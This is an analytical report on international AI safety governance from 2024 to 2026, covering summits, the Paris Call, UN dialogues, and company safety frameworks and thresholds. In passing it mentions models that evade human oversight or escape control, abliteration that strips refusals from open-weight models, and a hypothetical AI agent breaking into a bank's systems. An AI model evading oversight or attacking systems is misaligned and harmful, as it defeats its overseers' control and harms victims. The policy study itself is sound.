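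The last point is weaker than it sounds, because Ravindran included access to AI and cooperation across borders in the 60%. The point about framing is better, but it only explains why India would begin with benefits, not why the declaration mentions no risks. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda and the Philippines had all endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement, which included passages on weapons and on models that evade human oversight. Of the 27 countries behind that statement, 25 also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so most of them could presumably have accepted a sentence on severe risks. The American government's change of policy is a more likely obstacle than the priorities of developing countries.

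Kulkarni's comparison with earlier summits also slightly favors New Delhi. He counts 11 endorsers for Seoul, which is correct for the leaders' declaration but omits the 27 countries and the EU that endorsed the ministers' much more detailed text the next day.

Countries endorsed the guidance note and the resilience principles separately. Both were voluntary, like the declaration, but by April only 22 countries had endorsed each, about a quarter of those that endorsed the declaration. Some governments may have needed more time, since an official has to read and clear each document. But the low figures suggest that broad agreement on the declaration did not extend to the documents it mentions.

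Asked what the next host, Switzerland, should do differently in Geneva in 2027, Ravindran said he wanted outcomes people could act on and more resources to carry them out.

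## The United Nations dialogue, the Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit, July to November 2026

After New Delhi, the next summit in the series was 16 months away. In the meantime, other hosts took up AI safety in very different ways.

| Meeting or text | Who spoke or signed | What came out of it |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, 6 and 7 July | Ministers, ambassadors and officials, with companies and civil society | A summary by the two co-chairs |
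| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, issued by 9 November | A president and a prime minister, then other governments | An appeal with a growing list of signatories |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Leaders and heads of AI companies | One declaration with both groups' signatures |
| Bridgetown summit, 23 November | Leaders, ministers, companies and experts | A call to action that governments did not negotiate |

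### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution that member states adopted without a vote in August 2025, sets out the mandate for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussing international cooperation and sharing experience. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days. Its subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, gaps between countries' capacities, human rights and human oversight, but not military AI. The resolution also created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report to the Dialogue every year without prescribing policy.

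The first Dialogue produces a summary written by its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, rather than a text negotiated by governments. The summary is in effect a chair's statement. The 2027 co-chairs, however, must consult governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities. The General Assembly will review the Dialogue in the session that opens in September 2027 and can then decide whether it should continue.

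The co-chairs for 2026 were two ambassadors to the UN, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. According to the Global Network Initiative, Tammsaar described the Dialogue as a three-phase process, with preparation before the meeting and a summary and follow-up after it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that six months of consultations produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A large summit open to every government will therefore probably spend much of its time on capacity-building, whatever the scientists and campaigners attending would prefer.

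Some ministers led discussions in Geneva because the United Nations had asked member states to nominate leaders, ministers or other senior representatives as co-chairs for the themes. Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led the theme of safe, secure and trustworthy AI with Rebecca Finlay of Partnership on AI, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley Park.

The other role was to read out national statements. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists two hours for the governments' plenary on the first morning, and the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* lists another hour and a half the next afternoon. More than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. At three minutes each, their statements would have filled at least three of the three and a half hours.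 When the plenary resumed on 7 July, the chair returned to the list of speakers and called Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who said that international cooperation was essential. The format gave ministers little opportunity to answer one another, although a moderated exchange with other guests followed.

Officials rather than ministers spoke for some of the most important participants. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States and emphasised adoption and economic growth. The office's director had spoken for the country himself in New Delhi. Roberto Viola spoke for the EU and warned against a race to the bottom.

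Secretary-General António Guterres opened the meeting with four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. On safety, he asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods of evaluating risk, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He also proposed that companies pledge to test any system accessible to children for dangers specific to them.

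Guterres called on every major AI company to publish the full carbon, water and land footprint of its systems, and to run all data centres on renewable energy by 2030. This was more demanding than anything ministers had agreed on sustainability. The Seoul ministers had only encouraged companies to consider their footprint. But Guterres was speaking for himself, and no government had to take a position on the proposal.

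The scientific panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, then presented its first report. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also found that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

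### How many newcomers, and what they agreed

Guterres told the opening session that 193 nations were taking part, but 193 is the number of UN members, all of which could attend. CADE reports 163 country delegations and more than 3,000 participants, while EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* gives figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants.

In November, Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This can't be literally right. It would leave only 52 of the 163 countries in Geneva with any experience of such talks, but at least 59 of them had endorsed the New Delhi declaration by late February, since 89 countries had endorsed it and only 30 UN members were missing from Geneva. Guterres may have been counting a narrower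 set of forums. His broader point still holds, because more than 70 of the countries in Geneva had not endorsed the New Delhi text.

The co-chairs' summary was public by 21 September. López and Tammsaar saw four areas of emerging convergence, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI has great promise, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
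- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

Capacity appears in two of these, but none concerns the testing or control of frontier models, although safety was one of the meeting's four themes. The result is closer to the governments' ranking before the meeting than to the other participants' ranking.

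Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, went much further than the summary. They argued that developers should release new systems only after independent tests "against agreed thresholds", publish their safety protocols and report incidents. They also proposed three steps that the UN could take at once: giving the panel's evidence a formal route into the negotiations before May 2027; assembling a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the OECD principles, the Hiroshima code and the promises that companies made in Seoul; and setting up a trust fund to pay for poorer countries to take part, like the one for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

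At a closed discussion among experts on 23 July, which Tanner and colleagues summarise without naming the participants, several saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the global South to influence AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and the next steps unclear. Both judgments are plausible. The Dialogue was designed to let governments hear one another before they negotiate, so its value depends heavily on whether they can agree on anything in New York.

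### September: the Security Council and the Call for Control

Safety became more prominent in the autumn, partly because of what AI companies said. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay wrote that in mid-September the heads of several leading AI developers publicly called for slower development, citing loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Days earlier, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, had warned G20 finance ministers and central bankers that AI was a new threat to an already shaky financial system.

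The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September. Because the Council deals with international peace and security, it can discuss the military uses that the Global Dialogue has to leave out. It can also bind states, though the United States and China are among the five members that can veto its resolutions. That day Guterres said that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", and that nobody could ignore the concerns of people working on the technology, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). The meeting raised the subject's diplomatic standing, and the signatories of the Paris Call later listed it among the efforts that had helped prepare for theirs.

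They also listed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway issued it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The call's central demand is that frontier models remain under human control. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

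Earlier texts treated the principle unevenly. At Bletchley, negotiators removed a line about systems that try to reduce human control. The Seoul ministers described models that evade oversight, but neither the 2025 Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentioned the problem. Now 32 governments have supported a text with "control" in its title.

Finland and Norway did this without a summit. An open appeal lets its drafters settle the wording before other governments decide whether to sign, which avoids the bargaining that softened the Bletchley draft. The disadvantage is that a government with objections can simply decline to sign. Supporting human control is also easy for a country that has no frontier developer to regulate, so the number of signatories is only modest evidence of what they would do.

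### The Paris Call's three commitments

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft took part. The Élysée published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published the same text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

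The signatories say they are building on several earlier efforts, including the Hiroshima process, the companies' promises in Seoul and the Evian meeting. They do not mention the Seoul ministers' statement, although it covers many of the same topics.

The commitment on **evaluation** is to establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The signatories single out cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and loss of control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository, which could include test methods and results. In Seoul, ministers had planned to share datasets among their institutes. A public repository could also help countries without an institute, if they have people who can use it.

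Under **accountability**, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent evaluation, but this depends on such standards existing. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, "including during training and internal use". This extends to unreleased models, whereas ministers in the Seoul statement wrote only about frameworks for models that are commercially or publicly available.

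The shutdown promise covers operations within a developer's own control, so it can't cover a copy of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. People can also edit those parameters so that the model no longer refuses dangerous requests, a technique called abliteration. Developers "acknowledge" this risk and the importance of addressing it, but promise no particular measure. Some signatories, such as Mistral AI, publish open-weight models. Governments recognise a need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

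The commitment on **incident reporting** is weaker than its opening sentence suggests. Signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", and they call rapid alerts essential. But in the detailed passage they only recognise the value of improving existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments make their firmest promise here on whistleblowing. They commit to offering confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation, and anyone could check in a year or two whether these channels exist.

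The signatories use "commit" or "committed" as a promise nine times, always about safety or the cooperation needed for it, whereas the Seoul ministers used "are committed" only for the spread of AI. But the text has no deadlines and no passage on AI's energy use or its effects on jobs.

### Who signed, and when

| Date | Count given by | States | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Government of the Netherlands | 9 | 9 |
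| 10 November | Stanciuc | 6 | 10 |
| 20 November | Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, in Global Issues | 17 | 10 |
| 23 November | Macron, in allAfrica | 18 | 11 |

The states on the Dutch list are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc counts fewer states, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but one more company, Sakana AI. Macron counted people, namely heads of state and government and "AI leaders", though each presumably represents a country or a company.

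Britain's signature makes its official explanation for refusing to endorse the Paris statement of 2025 more believable. Britain said at the time that the statement did not address hard questions of national security, though one could suspect that it really wanted to avoid a split with Washington. In November 2026 it signed a text that does deal with weapons and cyberattacks, even though the United States had not signed it.

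The joint signature is the most unusual part of the method. At Bletchley, the British hosts listed governments and companies together under a chair's statement on testing, and in Seoul the two groups made separate promises. In Paris they signed one declaration, with some duties for everyone and others for only one group, so each group can hold the other to its part. The drawback is that governments had to find wording acceptable to the companies they might regulate. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already chooses its own testers could probably claim to have met that promise without changing anything.

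Google, Meta and China had not signed by 10 November, Stanciuc reported. Google DeepMind and Meta had both been on the Bletchley list.

### The American absence

The United States did not sign either, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. An executive order that President Trump issued on 2 June helps explain why a finance minister attended talks about AI safety. It gave the Treasury a leading role, alongside two security agencies, in a voluntary scheme through which developers let the government see new models up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing or approval. A promise of strict compliance with safety standards, under the oversight of national authorities, would have been awkward for a government with that policy.

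The United States and China also had forums of their own, so neither needed the Paris Call to have partners. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in Washington supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

It matters that the United States had not joined, because its government has the most power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which are American companies. They promised to comply with standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. If the United States sets no binding standard, that promise will have most effect where other governments regulate the companies' products.

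### No shared limits

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call was too weak. According to Stanciuc, it objected that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The objection is accurate, because the signatories promise to evaluate dangerous capabilities but don't define a level of risk that no developer may exceed, or a consequence for exceeding it. The word "threshold" doesn't appear in the text, even though the Seoul ministers had planned to work on thresholds two and a half years earlier and Bogantes Zamora and Finlay had asked for them in September.

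It is defensible for the signatories to develop an evaluation framework before agreeing on limits, because a shared limit means little if every laboratory measures a different thing. If governments agreed to forbid any model that substantially helps a novice to make a pathogen, they would still need a common test of substantial help, which the promised framework could provide. But this defence would be stronger if the signatories had said that limits would follow, or had set a date for the framework.

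Macron's message to the Bridgetown summit two weeks later was the nearest thing to a reply. He argued that agreeing to the Call's principles should be a condition for access to markets. That would be a real sanction, at least if the EU adopted it, since few large AI companies could afford to lose European customers. It would answer the complaint that the Call lacks enforcement but would not supply the missing limits, because a company could accept every principle and still decide for itself how much risk was too much.

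Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). There it would need both the United States and China to agree, which the Paris method did not require.

### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The UN had expected about 150 participants, some of them online. More than 250 representatives took part, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. They came from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society. The organisers expected ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. They excluded military AI from the agenda and devoted one of the roundtables to access, inclusion and linguistic diversity.

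The hosts announced beforehand that governments would not negotiate an outcome. The *Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity* is therefore closest to a chair's statement, and the American diplomat's attendance does not show that Washington agrees with it. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the Bridgetown call urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the global South's AI capacity. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power.

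This emphasis is surprising for a summit on safety. Mottley's reason was that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a state that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, also connected the two. Her ministry described the summit's main message as human-centred, well-governed development with more evenly shared benefits, and Ranne said that the summit had heeded the Call for Control. Mottley reported that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, which is most likely the same appeal.

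### A framework that is not a treaty

At the summit, Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI risk management framework. It would include common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Countries would also get help putting these into practice. According to Xinhua, he wanted governments to develop the framework within a year.

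Gill tried to lower expectations before the summit. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", he said, but something countries could use to build their own safety infrastructure. A government might, for example, adopt the framework's testing methods and its definition of a serious incident, but decide for itself which models to allow. Guterres argued that comparable evaluations, common terms and openness about near misses would let countries learn from one another's problems.

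Much of this overlaps with the Paris Call. The main addition is help for countries that cannot do the work alone, and the main difference is who takes part. France started with willing governments and companies, so it could get signatures in a day. Guterres wants a text from the whole UN membership, including governments that have refused much milder language. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade them.

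### Testing a model, and cutting it off

Small states asked for two practical abilities in Bridgetown, one of which was to test AI systems themselves. The day before, the UN's scientific panel had published a brief on capacity-building that supported testing in a country's own languages. Models still perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, "from African languages to Caribbean creoles". A tester in Barbados could ask a chatbot the same medical questions in standard English and in the local creole, and have a doctor compare the answers. American or British evaluators are unlikely to run that test, and a developer might never notice if the answers in creole were worse.

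Countries also need people who can respond when something goes wrong. Gill, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. This capacity is roughly what the Seoul hosts meant by resilience, and it was largely missing from the New Delhi documents. The obstacle is money. India's Trusted AI Commons already aimed to help countries without a testing institute, but it lacked funds to develop tools. Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity, and the Bridgetown Call encourages investment, but neither guarantees funding.

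The other demand was for a "kill switch" to end access to a company's models in an emergency. When an interviewer asked Mottley whether her government should have one, she said yes and wanted it to be "a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a developer should pay when its AI agent breaks into a Barbadian bank's systems.

Mottley wants the customer's government to decide when a shutdown happens, whereas the shutdown mechanism in the Paris Call leaves that decision to the developer. A contract could require the company to block all access from Barbados within an agreed time of the government's instruction. That would work for a model that runs on the company's servers, but not for an open-weight model on somebody's own computer. Nor would it stop an attack by an agent operating from another country, which is a serious gap because the agent that hacked the bank might well be somebody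 else's.

In June, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and customers everywhere lost access without warning. A small state that depends on foreign AI may therefore be unable to turn a model off when it wants to, or to keep it on when another government objects. Mottley's condition of sale addresses only the first problem. Barbados also has little bargaining power, since a company would lose almost nothing by declining to sell there. Caribbean governments would do better to negotiate such terms together, or to get them written into the UN framework.

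At the summit, Brad Smith of Microsoft said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster, especially in the global South. Mottley said that only governments willing to regulate could rein in the concentration of power, and that "the horse has already bolted".

### Preparing for Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit of the series in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. On the day the dates became public, its environment minister, Albert Rösti, told the Global Dialogue in Geneva that AI governance must put people at the centre and called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). This suggests that companies, researchers and civil society will again take part alongside governments. Swissinfo's *Switzerland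 sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reports that the Swiss government outlined the summit on 12 August.

Switzerland does not separate ministers from leaders in the usual way. Seven ministers govern the country together as the Federal Council, and one of them serves as president for a year while continuing to run a department. Whoever welcomes foreign leaders to Geneva will therefore also be a minister. Rösti's department covers energy and communications as well as the environment, a combination that none of the hosts in Seoul had. If the department takes a large part in the preparations, participants at the summit could discuss data centres' electricity use with the minister responsible for electricity.

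The second Global Dialogue meets in New York in May, three to seven weeks before the summit Switzerland is hosting, and its co-chairs are supposed to have agreed common understandings with governments by then. G7 and G20 ministers have often finished their texts about three weeks before their leaders met, and the leaders then reused the wording. Switzerland could likewise reuse whatever wording governments accept in New York. That would save its negotiators some work, but the summit's text would then also reflect the priorities of the UN's members, who ranked capacity ahead of safety in 2026.

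## What became of the ministers' pledges

Most ministerial pledges on AI are too general to check. The table lists the few that are specific enough to check because they promised a product, such as a report or a set of guidelines. It also includes Seoul's request to companies about the environment and the companies' own promise to publish safety frameworks.

| Pledge | Who was to act | Deadline | Result by November 2026 | Main evidence |
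|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul: proposals on thresholds for severe risk | Governments, with companies, civil society and academics | Paris summit, February 2025 | Not kept: a consultation and a debate, but no joint proposals | OECD survey and side event in Paris |
| Seoul: final scientific report | Yoshua Bengio's group | Paris summit | Kept | Published shortly before the summit |
| Seoul: further reports on AI risk | Governments | None | Kept so far | Second edition in February 2026 |
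| Seoul: shared best practices and testing guidelines | AI safety institutes | None | Kept, slowly | Guidance completed around July 2026 |
| Seoul: shared evaluation datasets, "as appropriate" | AI safety institutes | None | Hard to verify | One institute advises withholding sensitive datasets |
| Seoul: attention to AI's environmental footprint | AI developers and deployers | None | Impossible to score | Ministers set no measure |
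| G7, 2023: ways to monitor the Hiroshima code | Digital ministers and the OECD | None | Kept | Reporting framework of February 2025 |
| G7, 2025: work plan on AI and energy | Ministers, on leaders' instructions | End of 2025 | Kept | Plan agreed in Toronto in October 2025 |
| Seoul companies: safety frameworks | 16 companies, later 20 | Paris summit | Partly kept | 12 published by December 2025 |

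### Thresholds: a survey instead of proposals

The Seoul ministers had less than nine months to develop proposals before the Paris summit, and they had not assigned the work to anyone. The OECD took on the most visible part. It opened a public consultation and later extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October 2024, according to its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*.

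OECD staff and outside researchers also surveyed experts. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 people, of whom 166 took part, and asked how far they agreed with 98 statements. They distinguished four main kinds of threshold:

- **Risk thresholds** state how likely and how severe a harm may be.
- **Capability thresholds** combine what a model can do with the safeguards that would be adequate at that level.
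- **Red lines** are capabilities that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards.
- **Training compute thresholds** depend on how much computation a developer used to train the model.

The experts generally wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce, and they wanted neither companies nor governments to set them alone. Most also thought that a company should tell the public when a model crosses one. They agreed much less on where a threshold should lie, and had no common view on how to justify it, how many levels there should be, or what else a company should do after a breach. They also thought that reliable methods for estimating the risks were lacking. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked directly whether thresholds were a suitable tool, so the questionnaire may have nudged respondents towards assuming that they were.

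Three of the researchers presented preliminary results to an expert group in November 2024, according to an OECD summary (2025). An official side event of the Paris summit then covered the subject for two hours on the morning of 7 February 2025. The programme, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), cites the Seoul ministers' ambition as part of the background. It lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear and aviation fields, but no ministers.

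The discussion at an event organised by Britain's safety institute and the OECD gives some idea of why proposals were hard to write. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Some participants doubted that anyone could set such a figure for frontier AI, which is new, changes constantly and has countless uses. Others replied, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, that the nuclear industry had also been new when it started to discuss thresholds. Afterwards the organisers still listed what to do when a model crosses a threshold as an open question.

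Governments collaborated with companies and academics as planned, but they produced no joint proposals for the summit. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* had urged the countries behind the Seoul statement to take first steps in Paris towards standard international thresholds, but the leaders' statement didn't mention thresholds. In August 2025, six months after the deadline, Schuett and colleagues wrote that it "remains unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate".

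The OECD's work might not have happened without the Seoul summit, which the researchers cite as a sign of growing interest in thresholds. The ministers in particular are harder to credit, because the companies' commitments and the interim scientific report, both from the same week or the week before, also dealt with thresholds and could have prompted the survey.

### What the companies supplied

While governments were discussing how to set thresholds, companies set their own. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a framework explaining how they would assess severe risks and at what point they would find them intolerable. All 16 said they would do so before the French summit, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models and to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities.

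Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models. Six had published nothing of the kind when METR compiled its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework only for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

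Some of the 12 frameworks omit things the companies had promised. Nine contain capability thresholds. In Seoul, every signatory promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't sufficiently reduce, but only nine frameworks have conditions for halting a model's deployment and only eight for halting its development.

The Seoul ministers were worried about models that could "meaningfully assist" people in making chemical or biological weapons. Several companies use similar language but differ in the details. The table paraphrases four of their thresholds as of December 2025.

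| Company | Whom the model would help | How much help crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it |
| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | Meaningful help with a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with having no generative AI |
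| Microsoft | People with medium skills, such as a science education | Meaningful help in developing and delivering a known threat |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different baselines in their definitions, and Anthropic's and Microsoft's definitions don't include one. The same model could therefore exceed one company's threshold but not another's. To set a shared threshold, governments would have to choose a baseline and a type of user, which is the kind of work the ministers had planned.

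The frameworks correspond less closely to the ministers' other main worry, models that evade human oversight. Google DeepMind covers misalignment, Magic covers autonomous replication, and Naver and xAI cover loss of control. Meta and G42 list only weapons and cyberattacks.

Some of these policies would have been published anyway. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. METR's first comparison, from August 2024, covered three policies. Most of the 12 came out after the Seoul summit, several in the week of the Paris summit, so the deadline very probably made a difference to companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. But the deadline was part of the companies' own commitments, which the Seoul summit's hosts had obtained the day before the ministers met.

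### How good are the frameworks?

Around the time of the Paris summit, CSIS wrote that many of the signatories had complied, though none presented its framework at the event. About a week after the summit, the Midas Project (2025), an advocacy group that tracks the companies' promises, found that most, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had "failed to live up to every component". These judgments are compatible, since Meta, for example, had published a framework but, in the group's view, left out part of what it promised.

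*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed assessment. It scored all 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The low scores are not simply due to impossible criteria, because a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

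Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Only Anthropic described something like an executive responsible for risk in detail, and seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their promises in later versions without clearly explaining why.

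The 18% figure shouldn't be taken too literally. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more or less than it has written down, and they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. The criteria also come from a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, helped write the assessment. The documents change quickly too, so a score from 2025 may no longer describe the rules a company follows. Anthropic was on version 2.2 of its policy in May 2025 and has since issued five more versions, most recently 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

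A study of a different set of promises suggests that signing a pledge doesn't by itself predict much about whether it will be kept. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) covers the 16 companies that made voluntary commitments to the American government in 2023 and 2024. It reports that the six in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, all scored at least 66%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%. The forum publishes technical advice on carrying out such commitments, including the Seoul ones, which may have helped. But its members are also among the richest and most closely watched AI companies, and might do better under any pledge.

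### The scientific report

Bengio's group published the first full International AI Safety Report less than two weeks before the Paris summit. It has since produced shorter updates between editions, including the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (November 2025), which covers technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time to "inform discussions" in New Delhi, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). More than 100 experts contributed. The report's writers had full discretion over the content, while 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

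Governments have supported the report more than they have cited it. The Seoul ministers gave it a paragraph, but the Paris statement of 2025 doesn't mention it. The New Delhi declaration doesn't name the report and never uses the phrase "AI safety". The declaration on AI safety and security that leaders and company heads signed in Paris on 9 November 2026 deals with testing, dangerous misuse and loss of control, which are all central to the report, but the text that the Government of the Netherlands published doesn't refer to it.

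The report may still have had some influence. Officials may well read it before a negotiation without quoting it afterwards, and Schuett and colleagues drew on it for their definition of advanced AI. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, which has to present its findings to governments every year. If the research reaches ministers, it may increasingly do so through that panel.

The first edition didn't depend on the Seoul ministers, because governments had already commissioned it at Bletchley Park. It's less clear whether later editions did. The Bletchley statement promised only one report, and in Seoul the ministers resolved to work together on "future evidence-based reports on AI risk". But Bengio and colleagues trace the mandate for the whole series to Bletchley. Scientists could have written a similar review without any summit, but 29 governments probably wouldn't have nominated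 people to advise on it.

### The network of institutes

The institutes' network began in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after leaders agreed to build one. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

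Every member of the network except Kenya had backed the leaders' plan for it. In the ministers' statement, 17 more countries joined a milder promise to cooperate, and of those, only Kenya has become a member. Germany and Italy backed the leaders' plan but aren't members in their own right, though the EU is. The ministers' support therefore added little to the membership. It could have made the institutes' work more acceptable to governments outside the network, but there is no direct evidence of that.

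In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The trade press noticed that "safety" had been dropped, and MLex ran the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

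The new name probably helped keep the United States involved. The American government refused to endorse the Paris statement, but ten months later its institute hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the institute, wrote the following February that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for good measurement science. This is franker than most summit language, and it suggests that governments with different policies can keep working together if the subject is technical enough.

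The network's first guidance document, meant for organisations that test other people's models, was complete by the time members met in Seoul in July 2026. Two testers can give the same model the same questions and get different scores because they used different settings, marked the answers by different rules, or put unequal effort into drawing out what the model can do. The guidance covers all three, as well as how to choose a test that suits the question being investigated and how to keep proper logs. It fits the Seoul ministers' plan for shared practices and testing guidelines fairly well, although it took two years.

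Sharing datasets is harder. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about how they work but use "selective disclosure" for datasets on weapons and cyberattacks, since people could misuse them and developers' models could learn the answers. The ministers' phrase "as appropriate" allows for this. Institutes could exchange sensitive datasets privately, but outsiders could not then check that they had.

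The institutes would probably have cooperated without the ministers, because leaders had agreed on the network the evening before and the United States had already announced its first meeting. It's less likely that they would have formed this particular network without the summits, because Britain created its institute for the Bletchley meeting and several other countries followed. In November 2026 the signatories of the Paris declaration on AI safety and security recognised that the network, a kind of body the governments at Bletchley didn't have, could help make test results comparable across regions.

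### Energy and the environment

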